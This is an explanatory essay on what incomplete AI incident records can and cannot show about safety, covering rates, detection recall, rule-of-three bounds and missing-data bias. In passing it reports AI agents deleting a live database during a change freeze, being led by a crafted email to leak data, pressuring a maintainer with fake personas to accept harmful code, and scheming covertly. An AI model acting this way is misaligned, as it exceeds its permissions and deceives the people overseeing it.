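# Incomplete AI incident data and what it can show about safety

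## What incident reports record and what they leave out

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permissions. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm, a coding agent deleting a live database, and a self-driving car hitting a parked van. Volunteers and researchers collect news stories about such events in public databases, companies notify regulators when the law requires it, and developers search the stored sessions of their own models. Regulators, insurers and developers cite these records when they argue about whether a system is safe or getting safer.

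Nearly all such records cover only part of a system's use. Aviation and medicine have had this problem for decades, and their regulators limit what they conclude from incident reports. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has funded a voluntary reporting scheme since 1976. The FAA recommends using the reports to find hazards but advises against using them to infer distributions or trends, because pilots and controllers report only a portion of similar events. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* includes a similar restriction for side effects of medicines. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs, because many events never reach the agency and publicity affects how many do.

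### One month of an invented fleet

Suppose a company offers a coding agent, and people run it in 1,000,000 sessions in one month. The fleet is all running copies and uses of the agent, including the company's internal use and test runs. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, which here is the million sessions. The company stores 600,000 of them. The other 400,000 belong to business customers whose contracts forbid storage. An automated classifier scans 200,000 of the stored sessions, picked at random, and staff check whatever it flags. They confirm 12 incidents, and the company publishes 5 of them.

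Since the example is invented, the true figures are available too.

| Part of the fleet | Sessions | Incidents that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 150 |
| Stored sessions | 600,000 | 60 |
| Examined sessions | 200,000 | 20 |

The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure, in this example 150 in a million sessions, or 1.5 per 10,000. Coverage is the share of the fleet's exposure that the company both records and examines, here 20%. Recall is the share of true incidents in the examined part that the detection method finds, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The sampling frame is the set of records from which the company drew the examined cases, here the 600,000 stored sessions. Ninety incidents lie outside the frame, so a better classifier would not find them.

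In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, the CDC, the US public-health agency, used "sensitivity" to mean the share of all cases in a population that a system detects. For the invented fleet, that is 12 out of 150, or 8%, which combines coverage and recall. The agency noted that measuring sensitivity usually takes data from outside the system, such as medical records or registries. The company has the same difficulty with recall. The 12 incidents it found contain no information about the 8 that the classifier missed. To estimate that number, people would have to read a random sample of sessions in full, and the sample would have to be large because there is only one incident per 10,000 sessions.

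An outsider who divides the 5 published incidents by the million sessions gets a rate of 0.05 per 10,000 sessions, one thirtieth of the true rate. This is too low because the numerator covers only a small, filtered part of the fleet, while the denominator covers all of it. Dividing the 12 confirmed incidents by the 200,000 examined sessions gives 0.6 per 10,000, and correcting for recall raises this to 1. That rate, though correct for the stored sessions, is a third too low for the whole fleet.

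### What counts as one incident, and as one unit of use

The number of incidents depends on what counts as an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents and separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which the registry classifies as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists that case as demonstrated only. A count that combines the two categories measures neither how much damage agents do nor how many weaknesses researchers have found.

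The number of incidents in a database depends on what counts as one incident. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. Under their rules, a campaign with many victims remains one record. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, can list an entire study as a single entry. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one such entry and covers nearly 700 cases.

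Denominators leave as much room for choice. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) uses hospitals as its hardest example. One could divide the number of adverse outcomes by the number of AI outputs, the number of clinical decisions those outputs informed, or the number of patient encounters in which a system was active. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. In the invented fleet, if a session contains 40 actions on average, 150 incidents per million sessions is the same as 3.75 per million actions. If the average session grows to 80 actions and the risk per action stays the same, the rate per session doubles.

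*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. This suggests that the denominator for a rate of database deletions should exclude sessions in which the agent had no access to a database, because including them lowers the rate even though no deletion was possible.

### Why a count can double

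Next month the company publishes 10 incidents instead of 5. The published count is a product:

published incidents = exposure × coverage × incident rate in the examined part × recall × share published

For the first month this gives 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.6 × 5/12 = 5. The count would rise to 10 if use doubled, if the failure rate doubled, if reviewers covered 400,000 sessions instead of 200,000, or if 10 of the 12 detected failures were published instead of 5. Santoro lists the same explanations for a doubling of reported AI harms (more failures, more deployment, better detection, more reporting), and the count alone cannot show which is responsible. With numbers this small, the increase could also be due to chance.

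The factors can also offset each other. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares autonomous vehicle incidents with the miles that companies must report to California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles drifted down. The paper concludes that the volume of incidents is explained by more driving rather than worse driving. However, the decline in the rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are consistent with an improvement but do not establish one.

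Changes in reporting can raise and lower incident counts at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build largely from news reports. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident becomes less newsworthy as incidents become routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting probably has the larger effect. Its other data series include the number of accounts that Anthropic has banned, which reflects how much the company invests in detection.

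### Five claims that people rest on incident data

1. A failure of this kind is possible.
2. At least so many incidents occurred.
3. The incident rate is about *r*.
4. The incident rate is below some limit.
5. One model, company or period is safer than another.

One verified report is enough to show that a failure is possible. In August 2026, Scientific American described a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on the behaviour of AI agents. In it, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wanted to get harmful code into a real open-source project, so it looked up who maintained the project and used invented online personas to press one maintainer to accept the code. If the institute's account is accurate, it disproves the claim that current agents never do this, however many times the agent had run before.

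A report is only someone's account, so it needs to be verified. The FAA does not investigate most of the reports in its scheme, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected screenshots and shared chat links from X, looking for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users had not set, or showed related behaviour. They treat their best cases as "real-world proofs of existence" for behaviour that researchers had mostly seen in experiments, but concede that some of the screenshots may be fake.

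A count of incidents is a reliable minimum only if every case in it has been verified to the same standard. Mengesha and colleagues call the number in a public database a hard lower bound, since true harm cannot be smaller than what people have already recorded, but their own example is less certain. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, to which they assign between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the entries are individual cases, so the thousands must come from the other six, which are reports of safety tests and composite narratives, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The total of 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues report in *Scheming in the wild* has a similar weakness. A language model graded the evidence for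 each incident and gave it at least 5 out of 9, but 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more.

Estimating a rate requires the exposure behind the count, an estimate of recall, and some reason to think that the unexamined sessions resemble the examined ones. Percentages from a catalogue do not supply these. Among the records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 81 of 336, or 24%. That share mostly reflects how many researchers' demonstrations the catalogue contains alongside events from the field, rather than the risk of harm. It rose to 40% when they removed the ten largest sources. They state that the registry cannot yield failure rates.

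### No incidents recorded, and no incidents

Claims that an incident rate is below some limit usually start from an absence of reported incidents. If a company publishes no incident reports for a month, its agent may have caused no incidents. It is also possible that the classifier missed them, that they happened in sessions nobody stored, or that the company didn't disclose them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, lists similar explanations for an absence of recorded harm: limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting, and chance.

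The AI Incident Database shows no incident with an autonomous vehicle in 46 of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared. Companies that test these vehicles in California must report their collisions to the state, and according to the paper they reported at least one in every month of the period. The paper gives that period as January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months in it, but the dates span 74, so the proportion of empty months is uncertain, though the gap between the two records is clear. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since the state requires reports of collisions that no newspaper would cover. Still, someone who read only the database would have thought those months were free of such incidents. Abraham and colleagues therefore label them "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against reading the label as proof that nothing happened.

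A report of no incidents is evidence about the incident rate only if readers know how thoroughly the company looked. If a company examines 200,000 of an agent's million sessions with a classifier that detects 60% of incidents, and finds none, the result is about as informative as finding none in 120,000 sessions with a perfect detector. A standard formula converts the 120,000 into an upper limit on the rate. Readers need to know the total number of sessions (exposure), the share examined (coverage) and the share of incidents the classifier detects (recall). Without the exposure, a rate has no denominator. If the coverage is missing, a reader may assume that the company checked all million sessions. And if nobody has measured recall, the 120,000 could as easily be 1,200, because a classifier that recognises no incidents returns a clean result whatever the agent does.

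### Comparisons between periods and between companies

The CDC advises that surveillance can miss most cases and still track a trend, as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they prefer trends to absolute numbers. That condition is hard to meet for AI incidents, because greater awareness of a disease and new diagnostic tests both change sensitivity, and AI has had many equivalents of both.

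Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, an increase by a factor of 4.9. They compared this with the volume of posts on X, where posts that passed their first filter for possible scheming grew by a factor of 1.7 and posts that paired AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. This is decent evidence that the rise was not simply due to people on X complaining more about AI. The comparison can't rule out wider use of agents, because nobody counted the sessions in which people ran them. The researchers leave open whether that, the models' behaviour or better-documented posts caused the rise.

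Incident counts are no easier to compare between companies than between months. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The paper cautions that databases that rely on media reports over-represent large, English-speaking firms. OpenAI's products also have a huge number of users. A small developer with no entries may have a safer model, few customers, or no journalists covering it.

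### Enough of the record, and the right part of it

A record can be sufficient without being representative, or representative without being sufficient. It is sufficient if it covers enough exposure to support the claim at the stated confidence. It is representative if the observed part of the fleet has the same incident rate as the whole, or if the observed rate can be adjusted for known differences so that it matches.

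Suppose the company persuades every customer to allow a small audit, draws 2,000 sessions at random from the full million, and has experts read each one without missing anything. The sample would be representative, but at the true rate of 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, it would contain no incidents about three times in four. Finding none would therefore barely help the company tell a rate of 1.5 from a rate of zero. Reading more randomly chosen sessions would solve this problem.

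Suppose instead that the experts read all 600,000 stored sessions and again miss no incidents. They find 60 and report a rate of 1 per 10,000, with a narrow margin of error. But the customers who forbid storage are the ones who let the agent work on live systems, and their sessions go wrong more than twice as often. Stored sessions from later months would give much the same figure. To find the overall rate of 1.5 per 10,000, the company needs evidence about the sessions it does not store.

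## How much use without incidents is enough

If the sessions a company examines are a fair sample of its whole fleet, and each session's outcome is independent of the others, the only open question is how many sessions the company has to examine. The audit of 2,000 random sessions in the invented fleet was too small to be of much use, and a short calculation gives the size it would have needed.

### The rule of three

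If each session has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance that *n* independent sessions all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

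Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero incidents in 10,000 sessions puts the upper bound on the incident rate at 3 per 10,000. Zero in the audit of 2,000 sessions would have put it at 15 per 10,000, ten times the invented fleet's true rate. A company needs 3 million sessions without an incident to claim a rate below 1 per million.

The failure rate could lie anywhere below the bound. An agent that never fails will complete 10,000 sessions without a failure, but an agent that fails on average once in 100,000 sessions also has about a 90% chance of doing so.

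If incidents do turn up, the bound comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events. For one incident, the bound is the expected number μ at which a count of zero or one would have only a 5% probability. Solving e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 4.74, and dividing by *n* gives the bound on the rate. The same method gives the bounds for two and three incidents.

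| Incidents found | Multiplier | Upper bound from 10,000 sessions | Sessions needed to claim less than 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 per 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 per 10,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 per 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.8 per 10,000 | 77,500 |

One incident raises the required number of sessions by more than half. The company should set that number in advance, because if it adds sessions after every incident until the bound looks acceptable, its confidence in the bound is lower than 95%.

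### Missed incidents

These bounds assume that the company notices every incident. At a recall of 50%, the rate of detected incidents is half the true rate, and a clean record limits only the detected rate. The bound on the true rate becomes

3/(*n* × recall)

If a scan of 10,000 sessions finds no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3 per 10,000 at full recall and 6 per 10,000 at 50% recall. A company that scans 200,000 sessions with 60% recall and finds nothing can claim a rate below 3/120,000, or 2.5 per 100,000.

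Recall is itself an estimate, often from a small test. Suppose staff plant 20 known incidents and the classifier finds 10, for a measured recall of 50%. The true recall could plausibly be as low as 30%. Using 30% in the formula raises the bound for 10,000 sessions to 10 per 10,000. Even this cautious bound has only 90% confidence, because the recall estimate and the inference from the clean record can each be wrong 5% of the time.

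Average recall can also hide large differences between kinds of incident. A classifier with 50% recall might find every deleted database and none of the cases in which an agent conceals what it did. In that case, 10,000 sessions with no flagged incidents would put no upper limit on the rate of concealment.

### Sessions that fail together

Many sessions are not independent. One customer may start a hundred on the same afternoon, with the same instructions and the same badly configured database. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together, so a system that receives one often receives several in a row. A first failure can corrupt the program's state and make the next failure more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when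 an aircraft flies into rough weather.

A standard correction from survey statistics replaces the number of sessions with a smaller, effective number:

effective *n* = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

*m* is the number of sessions in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation within clusters. ρ is 0 if the sessions are independent and 1 if all sessions in a cluster share the same outcome. When incidents are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a given other session in the cluster goes wrong once one has. In clusters of 100 with ρ = 0.1, each incident comes with 9.9 others on average. The 10,000 sessions then count as 10,000/10.9, or about 917, and a record with no incidents gives a bound of 33 per 10,000 instead of 3. This bound is approximate because the formula was built for the variance of an average.

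The company can't estimate ρ from a record with no incidents, because correlation between incidents can only be observed when incidents occur. It has to take the value from earlier failures or similar systems, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. Under that assumption, the 10,000 sessions provide as much evidence as 100 independent sessions, one for each group.

Salako and Zhao studied how a reliability claim is affected by wrongly assuming that the outcomes of successive uses are independent. The assumption is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes the claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a few failures justified more confidence in a system than no failures did, because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts. An unbroken run of successes doesn't provide that evidence, since a system that works for a long time and then fails many times in a row could also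 produce one.

### Showing that a new version is safer

Comparing two rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one. In the invented fleet, the published count rose from 5 incidents in one month to 10 in the next. If nothing had changed and the 15 incidents had fallen at random into two equal months, the second month would still have had 10 or more about 15% of the time.

Suppose a serious kind of incident happens once in 100,000 sessions, and the company believes that a new version halves this. The number of sessions it must examine for each version is approximately

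*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 holds the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power of the test, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, at 80%. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per 100,000, the formula gives 4.7 million, so the company needs roughly 5 million sessions per version. It would expect about 50 incidents from the old version and 25 from the new one. For a 20% improvement instead of a halving, the requirement rises to about 35 million per version.

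Imperfect recall also raises the number of sessions needed, from 4.7 million to 7.8 million at 60% recall. A company that examines 200,000 sessions a month would need more than three years for each version, and few companies keep one version of an agent in use for that long. Recall must also be the same for both versions, since a drop from 60% to 30% would halve the number of detected incidents even if safety didn't change.

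### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They asked how many test miles would show that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

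That is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a rate and to prove an improvement, and repeated the calculations for more frequent events.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
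| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, at 80% power | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the distance in the last row. That estimate is optimistic because it treats the human rate as exactly known, when police records miss many crashes and human driving gets safer over the decades. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars. For crashes, though, a test programme could cover the required distances.

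A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, asked why the calculation assumed only 100 vehicles. If 100,000 cars each drove one hour a day on 250 days of the year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in just over five months. This is a fair objection to the number of years, and it applies even more to AI agents, which can run millions of sessions in a month. But a fleet of that size consists mostly of cars in ordinary use, so while the evidence is being collected, the public bears the risk that the test was supposed to rule out.

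### Failure rates too low to test

In the same discussion, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report mentioned neither of its predecessors in aerospace. Both appeared in 1993 and dealt with software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. A common requirement for such systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

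Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation says about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no opinion about it. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer with no other evidence must watch a system run without failing for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. If the goal is to show a median time to failure of a million hours with a thousand-hour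 test, the observer must more or less believe in the million hours from the start.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single unit and 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. They calculated that a test with low risks of both rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one would need three failures, which raises the 114 years to 342.

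They also considered whether engineers could reach such a rate by testing software and fixing the bugs they found. They extrapolated from the decline in the failure rate of six experimental programs as programmers removed bugs, and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. It would take this long because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain almost never cause one.

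Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly in a test, so that years of service fit into a short trial. A system that receives one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days of testing. They ruled this out for flight control because inputs there already arrive ten or more times a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their argument almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheaper computing had made large simulated tests more practical. They pointed out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment, especially to whether the program that judges each outcome can be trusted, which is the recall problem again. They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, which had never set one numerical limit for all software. What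 a test can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and a busy AI agent can easily run enough sessions to test a limit of 1 incident in 10,000.

### Adding evidence from before the test

If operation alone can't support the claim, the assessor also needs evidence from elsewhere and can combine the two using Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses what is known before the test, and updates it with the results. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. Someone who picks a convenient one may add assumptions without noticing.

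Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied to autonomous vehicles, the assessor must supply:

- a goal ε, well below the limit *p* that the assessor wants to claim, and a confidence θ that the system already meets it;
- a floor below which the rate cannot lie, for example 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

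Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim and uses that. If there have been no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above *p*. After *n* clean miles, the odds in favour of the claim are then approximately

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(*n*(*p* − ε))

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human fatality rate and ε to a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal then needs 69 million miles without a fatality, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Putting θ = 0.5 into the formula gives 273 million, nearly the same as RAND's 275 million. But RAND's 95% means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the car is within the limit,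 given the test and the prior.

Prior confidence also reduces the amount of incident-free use needed to support a claim about an AI agent. An assessor who is 90% confident that an agent meets a goal of 3 incidents per million sessions would need about 2,500 incident-free sessions, instead of 10,000, to claim a rate below 3 per 10,000. But no amount of incident-free use will support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's prior contains no information about rates below it.

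The conclusion therefore depends on how we estimate θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. A comparable safeguard for an AI agent could be a permission check outside the model that blocks every command to delete a database. Verifying that check would justify high confidence that the agent won't delete a database, but not that it won't do harm with the commands it is allowed to use.

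A good track record supports less confidence than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a θ of 0.9 takes eight successes out of eight. A success here means a system that met the goal ε. If ε is a hundredth of *p*, confirming from operation alone that a system met it takes about a hundred times as much use as confirming the original claim. The eight systems must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

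The method also requires many more miles than the Poisson calculation after a death. With one death, supporting a limit of 4.12 per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles even with θ at 0.9, while the Poisson multiplier of 4.74 would require 1.15 billion. The difference comes from the floor, which has no effect on a clean record. After a failure, the worst prior moves the assessor's 90% from ε down to the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car belongs in the unsafe 10%. It is debatable whether such a prior is realistic, but the assessor gave no reason to exclude it.

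This caution can fail if the record lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can let a car proceed or intervene. It can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a hazard, but some logs record only that it failed, not how. They show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An AI company has the same kind of record if it logs both a rude reply and a leaked password as a "policy violation".

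### New versions, tools and permissions

All these calculations assume an unchanging system in stable conditions. A system's failure rate depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose an agent has completed 100,000 sessions with permission to read a database but not to change it, and the company then allows it to write. The count of sessions in which it could have accidentally deleted data starts at zero. The old sessions still count for incidents that the new permission can't affect, such as rude replies. Adding a tool likewise starts the count at zero for every kind of incident that the tool makes possible.

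A new model version is harder to account for because it can change the agent's behaviour in every session. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even a repair can make software worse, with no upper limit to the harm, and that running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. They accepted that evidence can accumulate over a series of small changes if engineers understand how each part affects the whole. Retraining a model rarely meets that condition.

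Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record still counts as evidence after a system changes. For example, version A of a car might have driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim for A, and the assessor has some confidence that version B is no worse.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
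| 80% | about 170 million |

If there is a 1% doubt that B is at least as safe as A, B needs more than a quarter of the miles required in the original test. With a 20% doubt, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's clean record, because the 90% prior confidence in the goal applied only to A. It carries over to B only through the weaker belief that B is no worse. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for A, the old version, increases the miles B needs. An extremely long record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for B to be worse.

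A company that changes its agent often has little time to collect a large count of failure-free uses for any one version. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that builds up the count in stages. The first stage exposes few people to the new system, and each later stage expands its use only as far as the failure-free operation so far justifies.

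## When the observed part can stand for the whole fleet

The incident rate of a fleet is a weighted average of two rates, one for the sessions the company observes and one for those it does not:

fleet rate = coverage × observed rate + (1 − coverage) × unobserved rate

In the invented fleet, the stored 60% of sessions had 1 incident per 10,000 and the other 40% had 2.25, so the fleet rate was 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.5. A real company knows its coverage and can measure the observed rate by reading everything it has stored, but it doesn't know the unobserved rate.

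A rarer kind of incident is the agent deleting a customer's live data. Suppose staff read all 600,000 stored sessions, miss nothing, and find 6 deletions, an observed rate of 10 per million. The company can report that rate for the whole fleet only by assuming that the agent deletes data at the same rate in the 400,000 sessions that nobody saw.

### The range without assumptions

The agent might have deleted data in none of the unobserved sessions or in all of them, so the million sessions contain between 6 and 400,006 deletions. Statisticians call these figures worst-case bounds. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, credits the economist Charles Manski with first deriving such bounds in 1990, by replacing an unknown average with the lowest and highest values it could take. Horowitz and Manski (1995) applied the idea to people who don't answer surveys. Bounds don't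 require untestable assumptions about the missing answers, but a single figure for the whole population does, except in special cases.

The distance between the bounds equals the unobserved share of the fleet, here 40 percentage points, and reading the stored sessions more carefully does not reduce it. The company could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 without any assumption only if fewer than 100 of its million sessions were unobserved. The upper bound is therefore of little use for rare incidents, though the lower bound of 6 deletions is reliable. Both bounds are informative for frequent behaviour. If the agent ignores an instruction in 70% of the observed sessions, it does so in between 42% and 82% of all sessions.

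A single assumption can greatly narrow the range. If the unobserved rate is at most five times the observed rate, the fleet rate is at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per million. The company has to justify the factor of five, because nearly all of the reduction comes from it.

The limit of 26 applies only to this month's deletions. To set a limit on the agent's underlying rate, the company must also allow for chance variation in the number of deletions it found, which was 6. The Poisson method behind the rule of three puts the underlying rate in the observed part below 19.7 per million, which raises the limit for the fleet to 51.

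### Why sessions go unobserved

How well the observed sessions represent the rest depends on why the rest are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the reason data are missing. He used the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random", which statisticians have since developed into three categories.

Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. This would be true of the company's records if it used a random number generator to pick which 60% of sessions to store. The observed rate would then differ from the fleet rate only by chance.

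Data are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst knows about. Suppose sessions go wrong more often for customers who let the agent run commands without approval, and these customers are also more likely to forbid storage. Suppose also that among customers with the same approval setting, stored and unstored sessions go wrong equally often. The overall observed rate is then too low, but the company can correct it because it knows the setting for every session.

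Data are missing not at random if the chance that a session goes unobserved depends on whether it contained an incident, even after the company accounts for known differences between sessions. An agent that wipes a server may wipe its own log as well, and a user may erase an embarrassing conversation, so the record can understate how often incidents happen. It can also overstate this, for example if the company keeps logs only when a customer complains.

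*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that researchers had used the term inconsistently. A developer who describes unlogged sessions as missing at random might mean that they were left out by random selection, or only that they resemble logged sessions of the same type. The logged sessions can't show whether even the weaker claim is true, because the evidence against it would be in the unlogged ones.

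The way incidents are detected can similarly affect which ones are recorded. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public incidents and found that 19 had triggered no monitoring alert and were discovered through audits, manual reviews or complaints. These 19 included all five evaluation failures, which took a median of 720 hours to detect. All four infrastructure failures had triggered an alert, and their median detection time was two hours. A company that relied on alerts would see its infrastructure failures but miss its evaluation failures. The true share of incidents that trigger no alert may be higher than 19 in 36, since the dataset cannot include incidents that nobody discovered.

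### How a small correlation distorts a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that results from averaging only part of a population. For incident rates it reads:

observed rate − fleet rate = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the coverage, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a fleet rate of *p*. The correlation ρ is between being observed and having an incident, across the whole fleet. It is positive if sessions with incidents are more likely to be observed, and negative if they are less likely. It averages zero under random sampling.

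Suppose the company observes half of its fleet, the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and the correlation is 0.001. The square root of (1 − *f*)/*f* is then 1 and σ is 0.00316, so the error is 0.00000316, or 0.32 per 100,000. The company would report 1.32 per 100,000 instead of 1, or 0.68 if the correlation were −0.001, so its estimate would be off by about a third in either case.

In a fleet of 10 million sessions with 100 incidents, a correlation of only 0.001 between being observed and having an incident means that the observed half contains 66 of the incidents instead of 50. The correlation cannot be large when incidents are this rare. Meng's limits imply a maximum of 0.0032 in this example, which would require all 100 incidents to fall in the observed half.

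Meng also relates the correlation to a more familiar quantity, the difference Δ between the chance of observing a session with an incident and the chance of observing one without. For rare incidents, the formula then reduces to:

relative error ≈ Δ/*f*

In the example, the company observes 66% of sessions with incidents and 50% of the others, so the relative error is 0.16/0.5, or about a third as before. This error doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. Collecting ten times as many sessions in the same way leaves it unchanged, while the margin of error from a standard calculation shrinks around the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. If the correlation between having an incident and being observed were 0.001, observing 500 million sessions out of a billion would estimate the incident rate about as accurately as a random sample of 1 million.

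His main example was the 2016 US presidential election. A large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and saying so to a pollster. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400.

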